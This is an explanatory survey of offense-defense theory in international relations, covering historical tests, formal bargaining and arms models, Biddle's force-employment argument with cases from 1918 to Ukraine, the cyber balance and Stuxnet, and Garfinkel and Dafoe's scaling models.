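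Blagden replies that physical conditions still limit what leaders can plausibly believe. A government may misjudge how hard it would be to cross a defended sea, but it is unlikely to overlook the sea itself. Fearon thinks his method captures leaders' beliefs as well as reality, because leaders tend to expect the next war to resemble the last several. Eighteenth-century princes, for example, expected sieges and were mostly right. This approach works in settled periods but fails at the turning points that matter most to the theory, such as 1792 and 1914.

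Blagden also points out that a list of wars omits the cases in which a strong defense deterred an attack, because it includes only wars that at least one side thought worth starting. He therefore looks at attacks that governments wanted to make but postponed. In 1940 the German army routed the British in France. Germany had the stronger army and strong reasons to finish the war, but it had to postpone its assault across the Channel.

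### Lieber's historical test

Lieber's four cases are railroads, the new artillery and small arms of the late nineteenth century, tanks, and nuclear weapons. Railroads and tanks increased mobility and the other two increased firepower, so the usual rule gives a clear prediction for each. He asks whether the rule held on the battlefield and whether beliefs about the technology led governments to start wars.

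The first three cases include the wars most often blamed on easy attack: Prussia's wars of unification between 1864 and 1871, and Germany's attacks in 1914 and 1939. In Blagden's summary, Lieber finds that leaders in all three wanted to improve their country's position by defeating its rivals, and that they used the technology of the day and developed doctrines and plans to suit that aim. He finds no spiral in which fear of the other side's weapons pushed reluctant states into fighting. He calls the pattern technological opportunism, meaning that ambitious states will turn almost any technology to offensive use. Even a fixed fortress helps them, because it frees troops to attack elsewhere.

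On Prussia, Lieber and Van Evera are closer than they look, since Van Evera also gives weapons only a modest part in those wars.

Nuclear weapons are a harder case for Lieber because offense-defense theory easily explains why the great powers have not fought one another directly since both superpowers had secure arsenals. Scholars on his side, who hold that states always seek more power, answer that the superpowers kept looking for ways to destroy each other's weapons before launch. Blagden replies that searching for a way to strike successfully makes sense only if the ease of attack matters.

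In *The New History of World War I and What It Means for International Relations Theory* (2007), Lieber challenges the "cult of the offensive" account of 1914. He argues that German leaders knew the war would probably be costly and might well be long, and chose it anyway to improve their position. If he is right, the most famous example of leaders misjudging the balance involved less misjudgment than that account claims.

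Lieber's account still includes a belief about whether attacking could succeed. German planners thought that skillful maneuver could overcome the defenders' tactical advantages, and they probably would not have invaded Belgium and France if they had thought it hopeless. Jack Snyder made a related point in a 2008 exchange with Lieber. Most states would like more power if they could gain it easily, and the dispute is over what counts as an opportunity.

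Blagden offers a compromise based on this idea, in which political ambitions and fears give states reasons to fight and the offense-defense balance affects whether they act on them. He calls the balance an intervening variable, a step between the cause and the outcome. This seems to fit 1940 better than either extreme, but it makes the balance much less of a general theory of war. It also weakens the hope that defensive forces will reassure other states, since a state can hide its aims or change them.

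### Two statistical tests

Systematic tests were scarce before the 2000s. Ted Hopf compared European wars in 1495–1521 with those in 1521–59 and found that they were about equally frequent. He judged that the offense-defense balance had not changed either. These findings are consistent with the theory, but they provide little evidence about whether the balance affects how often wars occur, because neither changed.

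Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005), in *Offense-Defense Theory*, tested the claims that shifts in the balance have an important effect on the number of wars and militarized disputes across the international system, and that the balance explains conflict better than rival theories do. Militarized disputes also include threats and shows of force. They used event-count models, which estimate how the number of events in each period depends on conditions at the time. Their results cast doubt on both claims, and some of the rival theories had important explanatory power.

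Adams, in *Attack and Conquer?*, reached the opposite conclusion. She studied great powers and nuclear states from 1800 to 1997 and found that military technology was a significant predictor of which of them attacked others and which were conquered. She treated technology that favors deterrence, such as nuclear weapons, as a third category alongside technology that favors offense or defense. A state that deters can punish an attacker even if it cannot stop the attack.

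The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because they differ in several ways that could produce opposite results. Gortzak and colleagues needed one value of the balance for the whole system at each date, which Glaser and Kaufmann think does not exist. Adams looked at a small group of powerful states, whose weapons are more alike. Conquest is also an easier test for the theory than war, because the balance is defined by how easy conquest is. Her finding on attack therefore carries more weight than her finding on conquest. Even so, anyone who codes the period after 1945 as one of deterrence is partly recording that nuclear powers did not conquer one another, and the long peace may have had other causes.

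### War before and after the French Revolution

Fearon applied his own method to Europe since 1648, using Levy's data set of great-power wars. He compared 1648 to 1789 with 1815 to 1913, because contemporaries saw the wars after 1792 as a sharp shift toward offense and the First World War as a sharp shift toward defense.

| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars involving a great power | 32 | 18 |
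| Wars with great powers on both sides | 20 | 4 |
| Such two-sided wars per year | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Median length of a war involving a great power | 4 years | Under 10 months |
| Average great-power battle deaths in such a war | 152,000 | 38,620 |

In the earlier period, engineers such as Louis XIV's Vauban had improved fortresses faster than artillery had improved at breaking them. Because an invader could not safely leave a fortress behind him, campaigns became a series of sieges. Frederick the Great complained that the most a prince could hope for was a small frontier town, or land that would not repay the interest on the war's cost. Nineteenth-century wars were usually short, and a battle or two decided many of them.

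Judging by the wars themselves, the defense was stronger in the first period and the offense in the second. Yet great powers fought one another more than three times as often in the first period, the opposite of what Jervis and Van Evera's arguments imply.

Two of Fearon's findings do support the standard view. Of 67 wars between states since 1815, 59 were between neighbors or countries separated by less than 150 miles of water, and distance hinders attackers. Nuclear weapons have also coincided with peace among the major powers. But Fearon cautions that neighbors have more to quarrel over, and that wars between great powers had been growing rarer since 1495, long before nuclear weapons existed.

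That long decline is also a problem for his own comparison. If great powers were fighting each other less and less for some other reason, the nineteenth century would look peaceful regardless of the balance. Four wars are also a small sample, and one of them, the Crimean War, was decided by a siege that lasted most of a year. The comparison is strong evidence against a simple rule that easier attack brings more war, but weaker evidence that easier attack brings peace.

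### Why a decisive war may frighten leaders

Fearon explains the pattern by arguing that, because war is destructive, there is usually some division of what two states dispute that both would prefer to fighting. He calls the set of such divisions the bargaining range. Negotiations are more likely to fail when this range is narrow, because fewer agreements are acceptable to both sides.

The edges of the range depend on how valuable each state thinks attacking would be. An easier attack raises that value and narrows the range. But improvements in transport and organization also make total victory or total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely. A ruler who cares more about surviving than about gaining another province will dislike that risk.

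In Fearon's numerical example, a state's satisfaction is the square root of its share of territory, so losing a province hurts more than gaining one helps. In the first case, war brings everything or nothing with equal chances, and average satisfaction is 0.5, the same as holding 25 percent for certain. In the second, war brings everything, half or nothing, each with a one-third chance, and average satisfaction is about 0.57, the same as holding about 32 percent for certain. Rather than fight, two such states would therefore accept any split between 25–75 and 75–25 in the first case, but only between 32–68 and 68–32 in the second, so all-or-nothing war leaves more room for peace.

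He thinks this is why eighteenth-century rulers fought so freely. They could wage war on their frontiers with little fear of losing the throne. After Napoleon had marched into one capital after another, rulers who went to war risked losing their regimes.

Fearon acknowledges that the same changes also have effects that work against peace. Fast transport rewards striking first, and decisive wars may do less damage than long stalemates. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question. The decades between 1871 and 1914 fit his argument, since the great powers in Europe believed that attack had the advantage and did not fight one another. July 1914 fits it badly, because leaders who believed in decisive offensives should have been terrified of them, yet they went to war. Van Evera's reply that almost no policymaker has ever cited easy conquest as a reason for caution is strongest in this case.

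### The U-shaped model

Bressler and colleagues instead ask how well off states are at each level of offensive advantage, counting the costs of peace as well as war. They extend Fearon's 2018 model, which treats arms spending as a cost of living without a world government because a state cannot consume or invest what it spends on weapons.

The model begins with two identical states that have fixed arms and choose whether to attack. In peace, each state pays for its arms every period and gets half of whatever is in dispute. If they fight, the loser disappears. The winner gets everything in dispute, gains some value from ruling the loser's land, and no longer needs arms, but it pays for the war.

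In an invented example, each state earns 1 per period and spends 0.1 on arms. Per period, the disputed issues are worth 0.2, ruling the other's land is worth 0.5, and the war costs the winner 0.1. Each state values the next period at 90 percent of the current one. Peace is worth 1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 1 per period, or 10 in total. An attacker keeps 0.9 in the first period, and victory is worth another 14.5. Attacking is therefore better only if the chance of winning is above about 63 percent.

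The chance of winning depends on a number m, the model's offense-defense balance. If the attacker has arms A and the defender has D, the attacker wins with probability

mA / (mA + D).

At m = 1 equal forces have equal chances of winning. At m = 1/3 the attacker needs three times the defender's arms for an even chance, and at m = 3 the defender needs three times the attacker's. With the fixed arms in the example, a state at peace gains by attacking once m passes about 1.7. But as soon as m is above 1, each state would rather attack than wait if it expects the other to attack.

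This first version supports the traditional view, except that nobody attacks at any value of m if the cost of war is so high that even certain victory is not worth having. In the example, this happens once the cost passes 0.64 per period. Nuclear weapons could have kept the peace this way without changing the balance.

The next version lets states choose how much to arm. To keep the peace, each must hold enough arms to make an attack unprofitable, even for a neighbor that spends its whole income on it. With the same invented numbers, that takes about 4 percent of income at m = 1/10 and 21 percent at m = 1/3. Above roughly m = 0.38, no amount of arms is enough and the states fight. So on the falling side of the U, peace first becomes more expensive as attack gets easier, and then breaks down.

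After that, making attack easier starts to help. When two states with equal arms fight, the extra chance of winning that one gains by spending a little more is proportional to m/(m + 1)², which is 0.25 at m = 1, about 0.19 at m = 3 and 0.09 at m = 9. Once attack has a large advantage, being the attacker matters more than having the bigger army, so states that care about the present spend less on arms and keep more for themselves. Perfectly patient states still spend everything on arms, because winning is worth so much to them.

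The last version treats a war as a series of operations. Each operation costs k and has a 1/(m + 1) probability of ending in stalemate, which leads to another operation. The expected cost of the war is k(m + 1)/m, which is 4k at m = 1/3, 2k at m = 1 and about 1.3k at m = 3. (Bressler and colleagues print the fraction upside down, which would make wars more costly as attack gets easier, but their conclusion matches the correct version.) Shorter wars raise welfare even when states are perfectly patient. A large enough jump in offensive advantage can then leave states better off than a heavily armed peace would, because war ends their rivalry for good.

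They use Napoleon to illustrate the point about spending. In 1805 he attacked Austria with 210,000 men, and in 1806 he attacked Prussia with 160,000 and reached Berlin in 19 days. Both times he used the army he already had. For the 1812 invasion of Russia, the distances were far greater and his army could not live off the land, so he spent months assembling 685,000 men, most of whom he lost. Their example of a rivalry that ended is sixteenth-century Japan, where larger permanent armies and siege cannons let three warlords unite a country that had been in civil war for over a century.

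The mathematics is sound enough, but the welfare gain depends heavily on the assumption that the winner can disarm. That is reasonable if there are only two states in the world, but if there are more, the winner faces the next rival. The history the paper cites includes a counterexample. Toyotomi Hideyoshi finished uniting Japan in 1590, was left with a huge, idle army, and invaded Korea two years later in a war that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. Welfare here also means the payoffs of states, so a conquered country gets zero, and its people then count only for what ruling them is worth to the conqueror.

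Bressler and colleagues themselves urge caution. States do best when defense is very strong, and a voluntary union would end the rivalry without a war. Leaders also often expect a quick victory but get years of attrition, as Japan did in China after 1937 and Iraq did in Iran after 1980.

The model cannot settle the argument with Fearon's 1997 paper, because its states care only about average payoffs and so have no extra fear of an all-or-nothing war. If real leaders are more fearful, easy attack may lead to fewer wars than the model implies.

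### Many balances instead of one

Arguments on both sides tend to speak of "the" balance. A recent essay on the blog The Course Correct calls this the most important misconception about the subject. The essay criticizes defensive acceleration, an approach that aims to make AI and biotechnology safe mainly by speeding up defensive inventions, but it uses three invented countries to make a general argument.

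Countryland wants half of mountainous Nationplace, and attacking would cost three times as much as defending, a balance of 3:1. If Countryland wanted the whole country, Nationplace would have to spread its small population over more territory, and the balance might be 1:1. Modestly better defenses in the half it wants could therefore tempt Countryland to try to take the whole country.

Each pair of countries also has two balances, one for each possible attacker. Suppose Nationplace can take half of exposed Countryland for a sixth of what it costs to defend, a balance of 1:6. Multiplying this by the 3:1 balance for an attack by Countryland gives 1:2, which the essay calls the compound balance, a term it takes from Glaser and Kaufmann. Countryland is bad at attacking but even worse at defending, so it may prefer to strike first. Nationplace is good at both but better at attacking. Both countries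 therefore lean toward attack, even though the balance favors the defense when Countryland attacks.

Countryland now builds walls that raise the 1:6 to 1:1. The compound balance becomes 3:1 and the border with Nationplace is calmer. But the third country, Stateground, has a stock of contagious biological weapons that it never used because it feared the disease would spread back. The walls remove that fear. If the balance between Countryland and Stateground falls to 1:50, the geometric mean of the two pairs is about 1:4, and the whole system favors attack more than it did before the walls.

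The example of walls that happen to contain an epidemic is contrived, and the choice of an average is arbitrary by the essay's own account. Someone could instead weight each conflict by the harm it would do, or look only at the worst one. A defensive improvement can still move an attack elsewhere or make a different attack safe to launch, and this general point does not depend on the example or the average.

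This objection assumes that the balance can be measured, since every step in the example uses a ratio for a particular attacker, target and aim. It counts against claims about a whole period or technology, including many in the debate over war since 1648, but not against Glaser and Kaufmann's estimates for particular pairs of states.

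## The view that skill and organization matter more than weapons

Glaser and Kaufmann estimate the balance by assuming that both sides use the best strategy open to them. Stephen Biddle thinks this leaves out what most often decides battles. In *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory* (2001), he argued that attacks succeed or fail mainly because of force employment, meaning how an army uses its troops and weapons. In his book *Military Power* (2004), he argued that force employment matters at least as much to victory and defeat as the size of the armies or the sophistication of their weapons.

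Earlier writers on tactics, experience and morale had mostly relied on subjective judgment. Biddle wanted to define skill in a way that an outsider could observe and put into a model. According to the Dupuy Institute, which studies past battles, he contrasted the earlier work on skill with theories that rely on technology. Some of those theories concern whether a period's weapons help the attacker. Others give the advantage to the side with better tanks and aircraft, whether it is attacking or defending. Biddle also found that common measures of national strength, such as population, predicted the winners of twentieth-century wars little better than a coin toss.

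Blagden notes that Biddle prefers to measure the balance by results, such as the attackers' casualties per defender or per unit of territory they take. Critics of Lynn-Jones's ratio say that nobody can observe how much an attacker would have needed to spend. Biddle's figures are easier to find, but they come from past battles and reflect how good the two armies were as well as how hard the attack was.

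### The modern system

By 1914, artillery and machine guns could destroy massed troops crossing open ground before they reached the enemy's trenches. During the First World War, armies responded by developing what Biddle calls the modern system, which lets soldiers move and fight with as little exposure to enemy fire as possible.

Attackers split into small groups that move separately, so one shell cannot hit many of them. They use cover, such as a fold in the ground that stops bullets, and concealment, such as woods or smoke that hides them. While one group moves, other groups and the artillery fire at the defenders to make them take cover. Infantry, tanks and artillery also work together, which soldiers call combined arms. Tanks can destroy the machine guns that stop infantry, and infantry can find the hidden anti-tank guns that tank crews miss.

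Defenders also hide and disperse, but an attacker can still concentrate on a narrow stretch of front and usually overrun the positions there. Defenders therefore prepare positions for many miles behind the front line and keep part of the army in reserve. This depth slows the attackers until the reserves arrive.

Suppose the defender needs three days to move its reserves to the point of attack, and careful attackers advance three miles a day. The attackers will get through a defense six miles deep before the reserves arrive, but not one twelve miles deep. They could cross the twelve miles in two days by moving twice as fast, but they would have to give up much of their cover. Depth also has a drawback for the defender, since every unit kept in the rear leaves the front line thinner.

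Biddle argues that better weapons have mainly raised the penalty for failing to use the modern system. A longer-range gun is deadly to a column of tanks in the open but much less dangerous to troops its crew cannot find. The result of an attack therefore depends heavily on which side has mastered the modern system.

| | Defender uses the modern system | Defender does not |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker uses the modern system | Limited gains at high cost | Breakthrough is possible, sometimes with few losses |
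| Attacker does not | Attack usually fails, even with many more troops and tanks | Numbers and weapons matter much more |

Many armies never develop the skill and organization needed to use modern weapons well. Soldiers need long training, junior leaders have to make decisions on their own, and a government has to accept losing ground early in a battle. A ruler who fears a coup may not want capable officers who act independently. A state can therefore spend heavily on modern weapons and gain little.

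### Three battles that separate skill from weapons and numbers

Biddle chose cases in which theories based on technology or numbers make clear predictions. In March 1918, Germany attacked the British in northern France with only a handful of tanks. The two sides' armies on the Western Front were close to equal in size, and nearly every attack there since 1914 had gained a few miles at most. These theories would predict another failure, but the Germans advanced about 40 miles in two weeks.

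In their March 1918 offensive, the Germans used a short, intense bombardment and small infantry groups that bypassed strongpoints. The British had begun to copy the German system of deep defense but had not finished building it. They kept too many troops near the front and had too few reserves behind the sector that the Germans hit hardest. Thick fog on the first morning and a large numerical advantage in that sector also helped the Germans. But earlier attackers, such as the British on the Somme in 1916, had also had large local advantages and had not broken through.

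Operation Goodwood, a British attack near Caen in July 1944, had the opposite result. The British did not break through, despite having more than a thousand tanks, control of the air and a very heavy opening bombardment. Their tanks moved over open ground ahead of most of the infantry, while much of the artillery was stuck in traffic behind them. The Germans had prepared positions about ten miles deep, with guns on high ground and armored reserves. The British gained about seven miles and had several hundred tanks knocked out. Historians still dispute whether General Montgomery wanted a breakthrough or mainly wanted to keep German armor away from the Americans, so the attack may not have failed, though British losses were heavy.

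The 1991 Gulf War is harder to use as evidence, because the United States and its allies had both better weapons and more skill than Iraq. Fewer than one in 3,000 of their soldiers died. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), Biddle compared units within the coalition to separate the effects of weapons and skill. US Marines also had very low losses, though they had 1960s-era tanks, thinly armored vehicles, and much less of the new technology. Iraq's Republican Guard stayed and fought, but it placed tanks behind loose piles of sand that made them easier to see and did not stop American shells. It also posted too few troops forward to give warning.

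Biddle then changed these conditions one at a time in computer simulations of one tank battle, 73 Easting. American losses rose sharply when the simulated Iraqis avoided their mistakes. He concluded that the new technology and the difference in skill had worked together, because advanced weapons let skilled troops do far more damage when the enemy made mistakes. This supports a narrower claim than "skill and organization matter more than weapons," since weapons mattered a great deal against an unskilled opponent.

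The three battles show that neither tanks nor superior numbers guarantee a breakthrough, and that an army can achieve one without tanks. They are too few to show how often skill decides wars.

### Ukraine since 2022

Some observers concluded from Russia's tank losses in 2022 that missiles and drones had made attack nearly impossible. Biddle disagreed in two essays, *Ukraine and the Future of Offensive Maneuver* (2022) and *Back in the Trenches* (2023). His main evidence is that the results of offensives in the war varied widely. Russia seized more than 40,000 square miles in the first weeks of the invasion. In September 2022 Ukraine retook more than 2,000 square miles near Kharkiv within weeks. Other offensives, such as Russia's attack on Bakhmut, gained little ground despite heavy losses. Both sides had much the same kinds of weapons throughout, so weapons alone cannot explain the difference.

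Biddle attributes the different results of Ukraine's 2022 Kharkiv offensive and its 2023 southern counteroffensive mainly to how Russia defended. Near Kharkiv, Russian troops held a thin line with few reserves behind it. By the summer of 2023, Russia had built deep belts of minefields and trenches in the south and had reserves to support them. Ukraine's counteroffensive there advanced about ten miles at best, and its new brigades had received only about five weeks of combined-arms training. Biddle notes that attackers have found it very hard to break through deep, well-supported defenses for more than a century, so the failure can be explained without a revolution in weapons.

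It is difficult to say how much of the 2023 result came from Ukrainian inexperience and how much from Russian mines and Ukraine's lack of air power. Biddle's argument depends only on the defense being deep, and Russia chose that depth. Ukraine's surprise attack on Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 also fits his argument. Ukrainian troops took several hundred square miles of a thinly defended area in about two weeks, even though both armies were already using large numbers of drones.

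Drones may still weaken the argument, because the modern system depends on moving without being found. If cheap drones can watch every field and hit individual soldiers, dispersion and concealment may no longer protect attackers well enough. Skill would still matter, but the weapons would change what even a skilled attacker can do.

### Skill in computer networks

Scholars of cyber conflict also disagree about how much technology determines outcomes. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds that they lean toward an offensive advantage but have not reached a consensus. In *Attack vs. Defense in Nation-State Cyber Operations*, the security writer Bruce Schneier gives two common reasons why attackers might have the advantage. Modern networks are very complex, and the attacker can choose when and how to strike while the defender has to guard against everything. In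 *The Offense-Defense Balance in Cyberspace*, Huntley and Shives quote the defense analyst Andrew Krepinevich's stronger claim that an attacker with the same resources as the defender will prevail.

In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton (2017) objects that writers use "offense-defense balance" to mean different things. Some mean the relative cost of attack and defense, some the payoff per unit of effort, and others the advantage of moving first. She defines the balance as the value of an attack minus its cost, compared with the value of defending minus its cost. Under this definition, an expensive attack can be worthwhile if the target is valuable enough, which Lynn-Jones's ratio would not capture because it counts only investment.

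In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, a policy brief on the same research, Slayton accepts that complexity helps attackers. She describes a race to find vulnerabilities, which attackers want to exploit and defenders want to repair. A larger system has more vulnerabilities, and defenders are unlikely to find them all in time.

Organizations can reduce the attackers' advantage. Software companies can check for common errors before they release a product. Defenders have full access to their own systems, while attackers have only limited ways in, and a well-run organization continually scans for weaknesses and installs updates. Slayton thinks attacks have mostly succeeded because the attackers had simple goals and the defenders managed their systems badly. A more skilled organization needs fewer resources to do the same job, whether attacking or defending.

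Attackers lose some of their advantage when they want to cause physical damage. They can break into a factory's computers without learning how its machines work. Engineers often pass this knowledge to one another without writing it down, so attackers may need spies on the ground, who are expensive and can be caught.

### What Stuxnet cost

Slayton tested these ideas on Stuxnet, a worm designed by the United States and Israel that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and became public in 2010. Lucas Kello had already cited the case to show how easy cyberattacks had become, and Jon Lindsay to show how hard they were.

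*Author's Response to Article Review 83* (Slayton, 2017) estimates that the Stuxnet attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran probably spent tens of millions on defense, so attacking cost roughly ten times as much as defending. Both sides appeared to value Iran's nuclear program at around $10 billion a year. Most of the costs were for skilled labor, including hackers, system administrators and nuclear engineers, and intelligence was a major expense for the attackers. Slayton estimates that the attack delayed Iran's program by less than three months.

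These figures do not by themselves show that the attack cost more than it was worth. If three months of delay were worth a quarter of $10 billion, the attackers would have gained up to $2.5 billion, several times what they spent. The true value may be much lower, because a short delay may not change whether Iran eventually gets a weapon, and Slayton thinks the attack probably made Iran more determined to enrich uranium. Under her own definition, it is therefore uncertain which side had the advantage, even though the comparison of costs clearly favors the defender.

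The costs are uncertain as well. Slayton calls them order-of-magnitude estimates and says she made them partly to show how uncertain such figures are. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier 2013) quotes Ralph Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems, who estimated that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack. The designers wanted the damage to look like ordinary equipment failure. Attackers who did not mind discovery could have spent much less, which would move the balance toward them without any change in technology or in Iran's defenses.

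Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objects that Stuxnet is probably an outlier. Natanz was a hardened plant with no outside network connection, which made it unusually hard to attack and fairly cheap to protect. Slayton replies that she chose the case because it was influential, and that other states also want to cause physical damage through computers. Russia did so by causing blackouts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. Her reply justifies studying Stuxnet, but Valeriano is right that the tenfold cost difference may not apply to an ordinary power company with many connected devices.

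### Deception on both sides

Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay, in *Weaving Tangled Webs* (2015), argue that people believe offense has the advantage because they confuse deception with attack. People and machines are easy to deceive on the internet, for example with an email that appears to come from a colleague. This helps an intruder get in, but intruders who want to do serious damage have to stay hidden while they learn about a complex target. The longer they stay and the more they do, the more likely they are to make a mistake that exposes them, so they may have to hold back.

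Defenders can use deception too. They can set up a honeypot, a false system that attracts intruders so defenders can study them, or fill real systems with false files. In the late 1980s Clifford Stoll, an astronomer managing computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, invented documents about missile defense to keep an intruder connected. The intruder spent long enough reading them for investigators to trace the call to West Germany. An attacker who knows such traps exist also has to spend effort checking whether stolen information is real.

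This argument applies best to spying and sabotage that depend on secrecy. Honeypots offer less protection against criminals who encrypt a company's files and then announce themselves to demand payment, because these criminals need to stay hidden only briefly. Honeypots also take skilled people to run, and the badly managed organizations that are easiest to break into are the least likely to have them.

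### Can anyone judge skill before a conflict?

If analysts infer skill from who won, the theory can explain any result. Biddle avoids this by looking at choices that are separate from the outcome, such as the depth of a defense, the share of troops in reserve and how attackers move. Some of these are visible beforehand. For example, commercial satellites photographed Russia's defensive belts in southern Ukraine months before the 2023 counteroffensive.

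It is much harder to judge how well an army's small units will fight than to measure its size and equipment. Before the Gulf War, several forecasts put American deaths in the thousands, but about 150 Americans died in battle. In early 2022, many Western analysts expected Russia to take Kyiv within days. Forecasters gave too much weight to the size and equipment of the Iraqi and Russian armies, which turned out to use them badly.

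Companies can rate their own cybersecurity practices with a capability maturity model, a scale for how consistently an organization manages its work. Slayton discusses such models but doubts that anyone can make precise predictions, because each system and operation is complex in its own way. Valeriano is more hopeful and suggests using war games and public records of breaches. Slayton answers that many breaches never become public and that intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts, which are part of the cost of an intrusion. In 2015 she asked an organizer of the National Security Agency's Cyber Defense Exercise how many attempts a successful intrusion took. He said that they did not record attempts because doing so would distract the participants, and that the exercise was too artificial to be a good source.

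Slayton concludes that the cyber balance exists only between particular adversaries with particular goals. A roundtable introduction in the scholarly review forum H-Diplo/ISSF similarly describes her view as some kinds of offense having an advantage against some kinds of defense. Biddle's evidence from land warfare supports a similar conclusion, and it suggests that the balance can change even between the same two opponents. Ukraine found Russian positions much harder to attack in 2023 than in 2022, after Russia had built deep defenses.

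Whether a difference in skill counts as a change in the balance depends partly on where skill enters the contest success function. Suppose the attacker's chance of winning is A / (A + 3D), where A and D are the attacker's and defender's effective investments. If both sides spend the same amount equally well, the attacker has a 25 percent chance. If poor training wastes half of the attacker's money, its chance falls to about 14 percent, but if both sides waste half, it returns to 25 percent. Glaser and Kaufmann would say that the balance stayed the same and only the effective investments changed. Biddle would count the difference as part of the balance, because it changes how hard the attack is for these two armies.

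A model that gives each army a fixed skill rating is too simple for Biddle's battles, because an attacker's gain from better methods depends on how the defender has deployed. The German methods of 1918 were very effective against a shallow, thinly supported British defense, and would have been much less effective if the British had finished building a deep one.

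## The view that rising investment helps attack first and defense later

Biddle and Slayton ask how well each side uses its resources, while Garfinkel and Dafoe hold weapons and skill constant and ask what happens when both sides invest more. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that equal increases, such as two neighboring countries each doubling their armies, often do not cancel out. In their models of ground invasions and of the search for software vulnerabilities, growth on both sides helps the attacker at low levels of investment and the defender at high levels.

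### How a fixed ratio hides the level of spending

Lynn-Jones's measure gives a conflict the same ratio, such as 3:1, at every level of spending. Garfinkel and Dafoe test this idea with the example of a country that builds a wall along its border. An attacker can go through any gap, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it.

Suppose the whole wall costs 100 million dollars, and an attacker can march through a gap for 10 million but needs 80 million to breach a finished wall. When the defender has spent 50 million on half a wall, the attacker needs only a fifth of that amount. When the defender has spent 100 million, the attacker needs four fifths as much. Doubling the defender's spending raises the attacker's costs eightfold, so the ratio between the two sides' costs depends on how much the defender has spent.

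Garfinkel and Dafoe's historical example is the Maginot Line, which France built along part of its eastern border but did not extend along the border with Belgium. The German plan of 1940 took advantage of the gap. Historical accounts suggest that cost was a significant reason for the gap, so Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defense would have done notably better if both countries had spent twice as much. The example is suggestive at best. France also had a diplomatic reason for the gap, because a wall there would have shut out Belgium, its ally when construction began. And if both countries had doubled their spending, Germany would have had far more tanks and aircraft to attack the longer line.

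Garfinkel and Dafoe define scaling using two measures derived from the contest success function. Success-from-a-ratio is how well the attacker does at a fixed ratio of investments, and ratio-for-success is the ratio at which the attacker reaches a given level of success. Scaling on either measure is offensive if the measure moves in the attacker's favor as the defender's investment grows, and defensive if it moves in the defender's favor. Offensive-then-defensive scaling is offensive at sufficiently low levels of investment and defensive at sufficiently high ones.

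These terms describe the direction of change, regardless of which side is ahead. If an attacker's chance of success at equal spending rises from 10 to 20 percent as both sides invest more, that is offensive scaling, even though the attacker will still usually lose. The gradual contest A / (A + 3D) shows no scaling, because the attacker's chance depends only on the ratio of investments.

### Armies on a front

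The British military writer Basil Liddell Hart was the first analyst to study the question in depth, in *The ratio of force to space*, an article he developed between 1958 and 1960. As Garfinkel and Dafoe summarize his argument, an army needs a certain density of troops to cover a front without gaps. Below that density, the attacker can mass its forces against a weak point and break through easily. John Mearsheimer and others later used the idea to estimate how large a force NATO needed to stop a Soviet invasion.

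Under the 3:1 rule, an old rule of thumb, an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength at the point of attack, partly because soldiers are more exposed when advancing than when behind cover. This differs from Lynn-Jones's 3:1, which compares everything the two sides invest. An attacker with no overall superiority can still reach 3:1 at one point by leaving the rest of the front thinly held.

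Such figures have long had critics. In March 1940, six weeks before Germany attacked France, a letter in The Spectator (1940) complained that other writers relied on a numerical factor "as if an operation of war were a laboratory experiment." The writer accepted that attackers need some superiority against an enemy entrenched in depth with secure flanks, but counted morale and skill as part of that superiority and thought surprise could change the figure.

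In 1991 Biddle and several coauthors built a model of ground combat with several dozen parameters. In the model, increasing both sides' forces helps the attacker capture territory when armies are small and hinders the attacker when they are large. Garfinkel and Dafoe built a much simpler model to isolate the mechanism behind this result.

In the model, the front has N points where the attacker might strike. At most M troops can usefully fight at each point, because a denser force gets in its own way and gives enemy artillery a better target. To break through, the attacker must destroy all the defenders at the point it attacks, and it loses B soldiers for each defender. The measure of success, S, is the size of the force that gets past the line, since a larger force can usually take more territory or attack the remaining defenders from behind.

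The model also assumes that the defender keeps its forces close to the border and cannot tell where the attack will come, that all points are alike, that no reinforcements arrive during the battle, and that each side's losses are proportional to the size of the opposing force. The defender then does best to put D/N troops at each point, because the attacker would target any point with fewer. The attacker does best to send M troops to as many points as it can. It loses B × D/N soldiers opening each point, however many follow, and the rest get through.

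The expected force that breaks through is the sum, over all N points, of

max{0, Aᵢ − B × min(M, D/N)}.

Here Aᵢ is the number of attackers at point i. It equals M at each point the attacker can fill, the remainder at the next point, and zero elsewhere.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give an example with 10 points, where each defending unit stops two attacking units (B = 2). One unit is the most troops that fit at a single point (M = 1). If each side has 2 units, the defender has 0.2 at each point. The attacker sends one unit to each of two points, loses 0.4 at each, and gets a total of 1.2 units through.

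| Forces on each side | Defenders at each point | Attackers lost at each point attacked | Force that breaks through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |

At low levels of investment, the attacker can concentrate ten times as many troops at one point as the defender has there, and larger armies produce larger breakthroughs. But the attacker can fit at most 1 unit at any point, so the defender gradually catches up as both armies grow. Once the defender has 5 units, the attacker loses a full unit clearing a single point, so no attacker can break through, however large its army. Even an attacker with 10 units, enough to strike every point at once, would lose all of them.

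Ratio-for-success follows the same pattern. To get one unit through, the attacker needs 1.4 units against a defender with 1, 1.8 against a defender with 2, and 5 against a defender with 4. The ratio of defending to attacking units therefore rises from about 0.7 to 1.1 and then falls to 0.8. Once the defender has 5 units, no attacking force is enough. If B is 3, as the 3:1 rule suggests, the defender reaches that point with only about 3.3 units.

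Rising investment helps the attacker at first only if success is measured by the absolute number of troops that break through. The share of the attacking army that breaks through falls from the start, from 80 percent in the first row to 60, 20 and 0 percent in the next three. The absolute number seems right for conquest, since an invader needs some minimum force to defeat the remaining defenders and hold a country. For a commander who mainly cares about casualties, the share may matter more, and by that measure growth on both sides would help the defender at every step.

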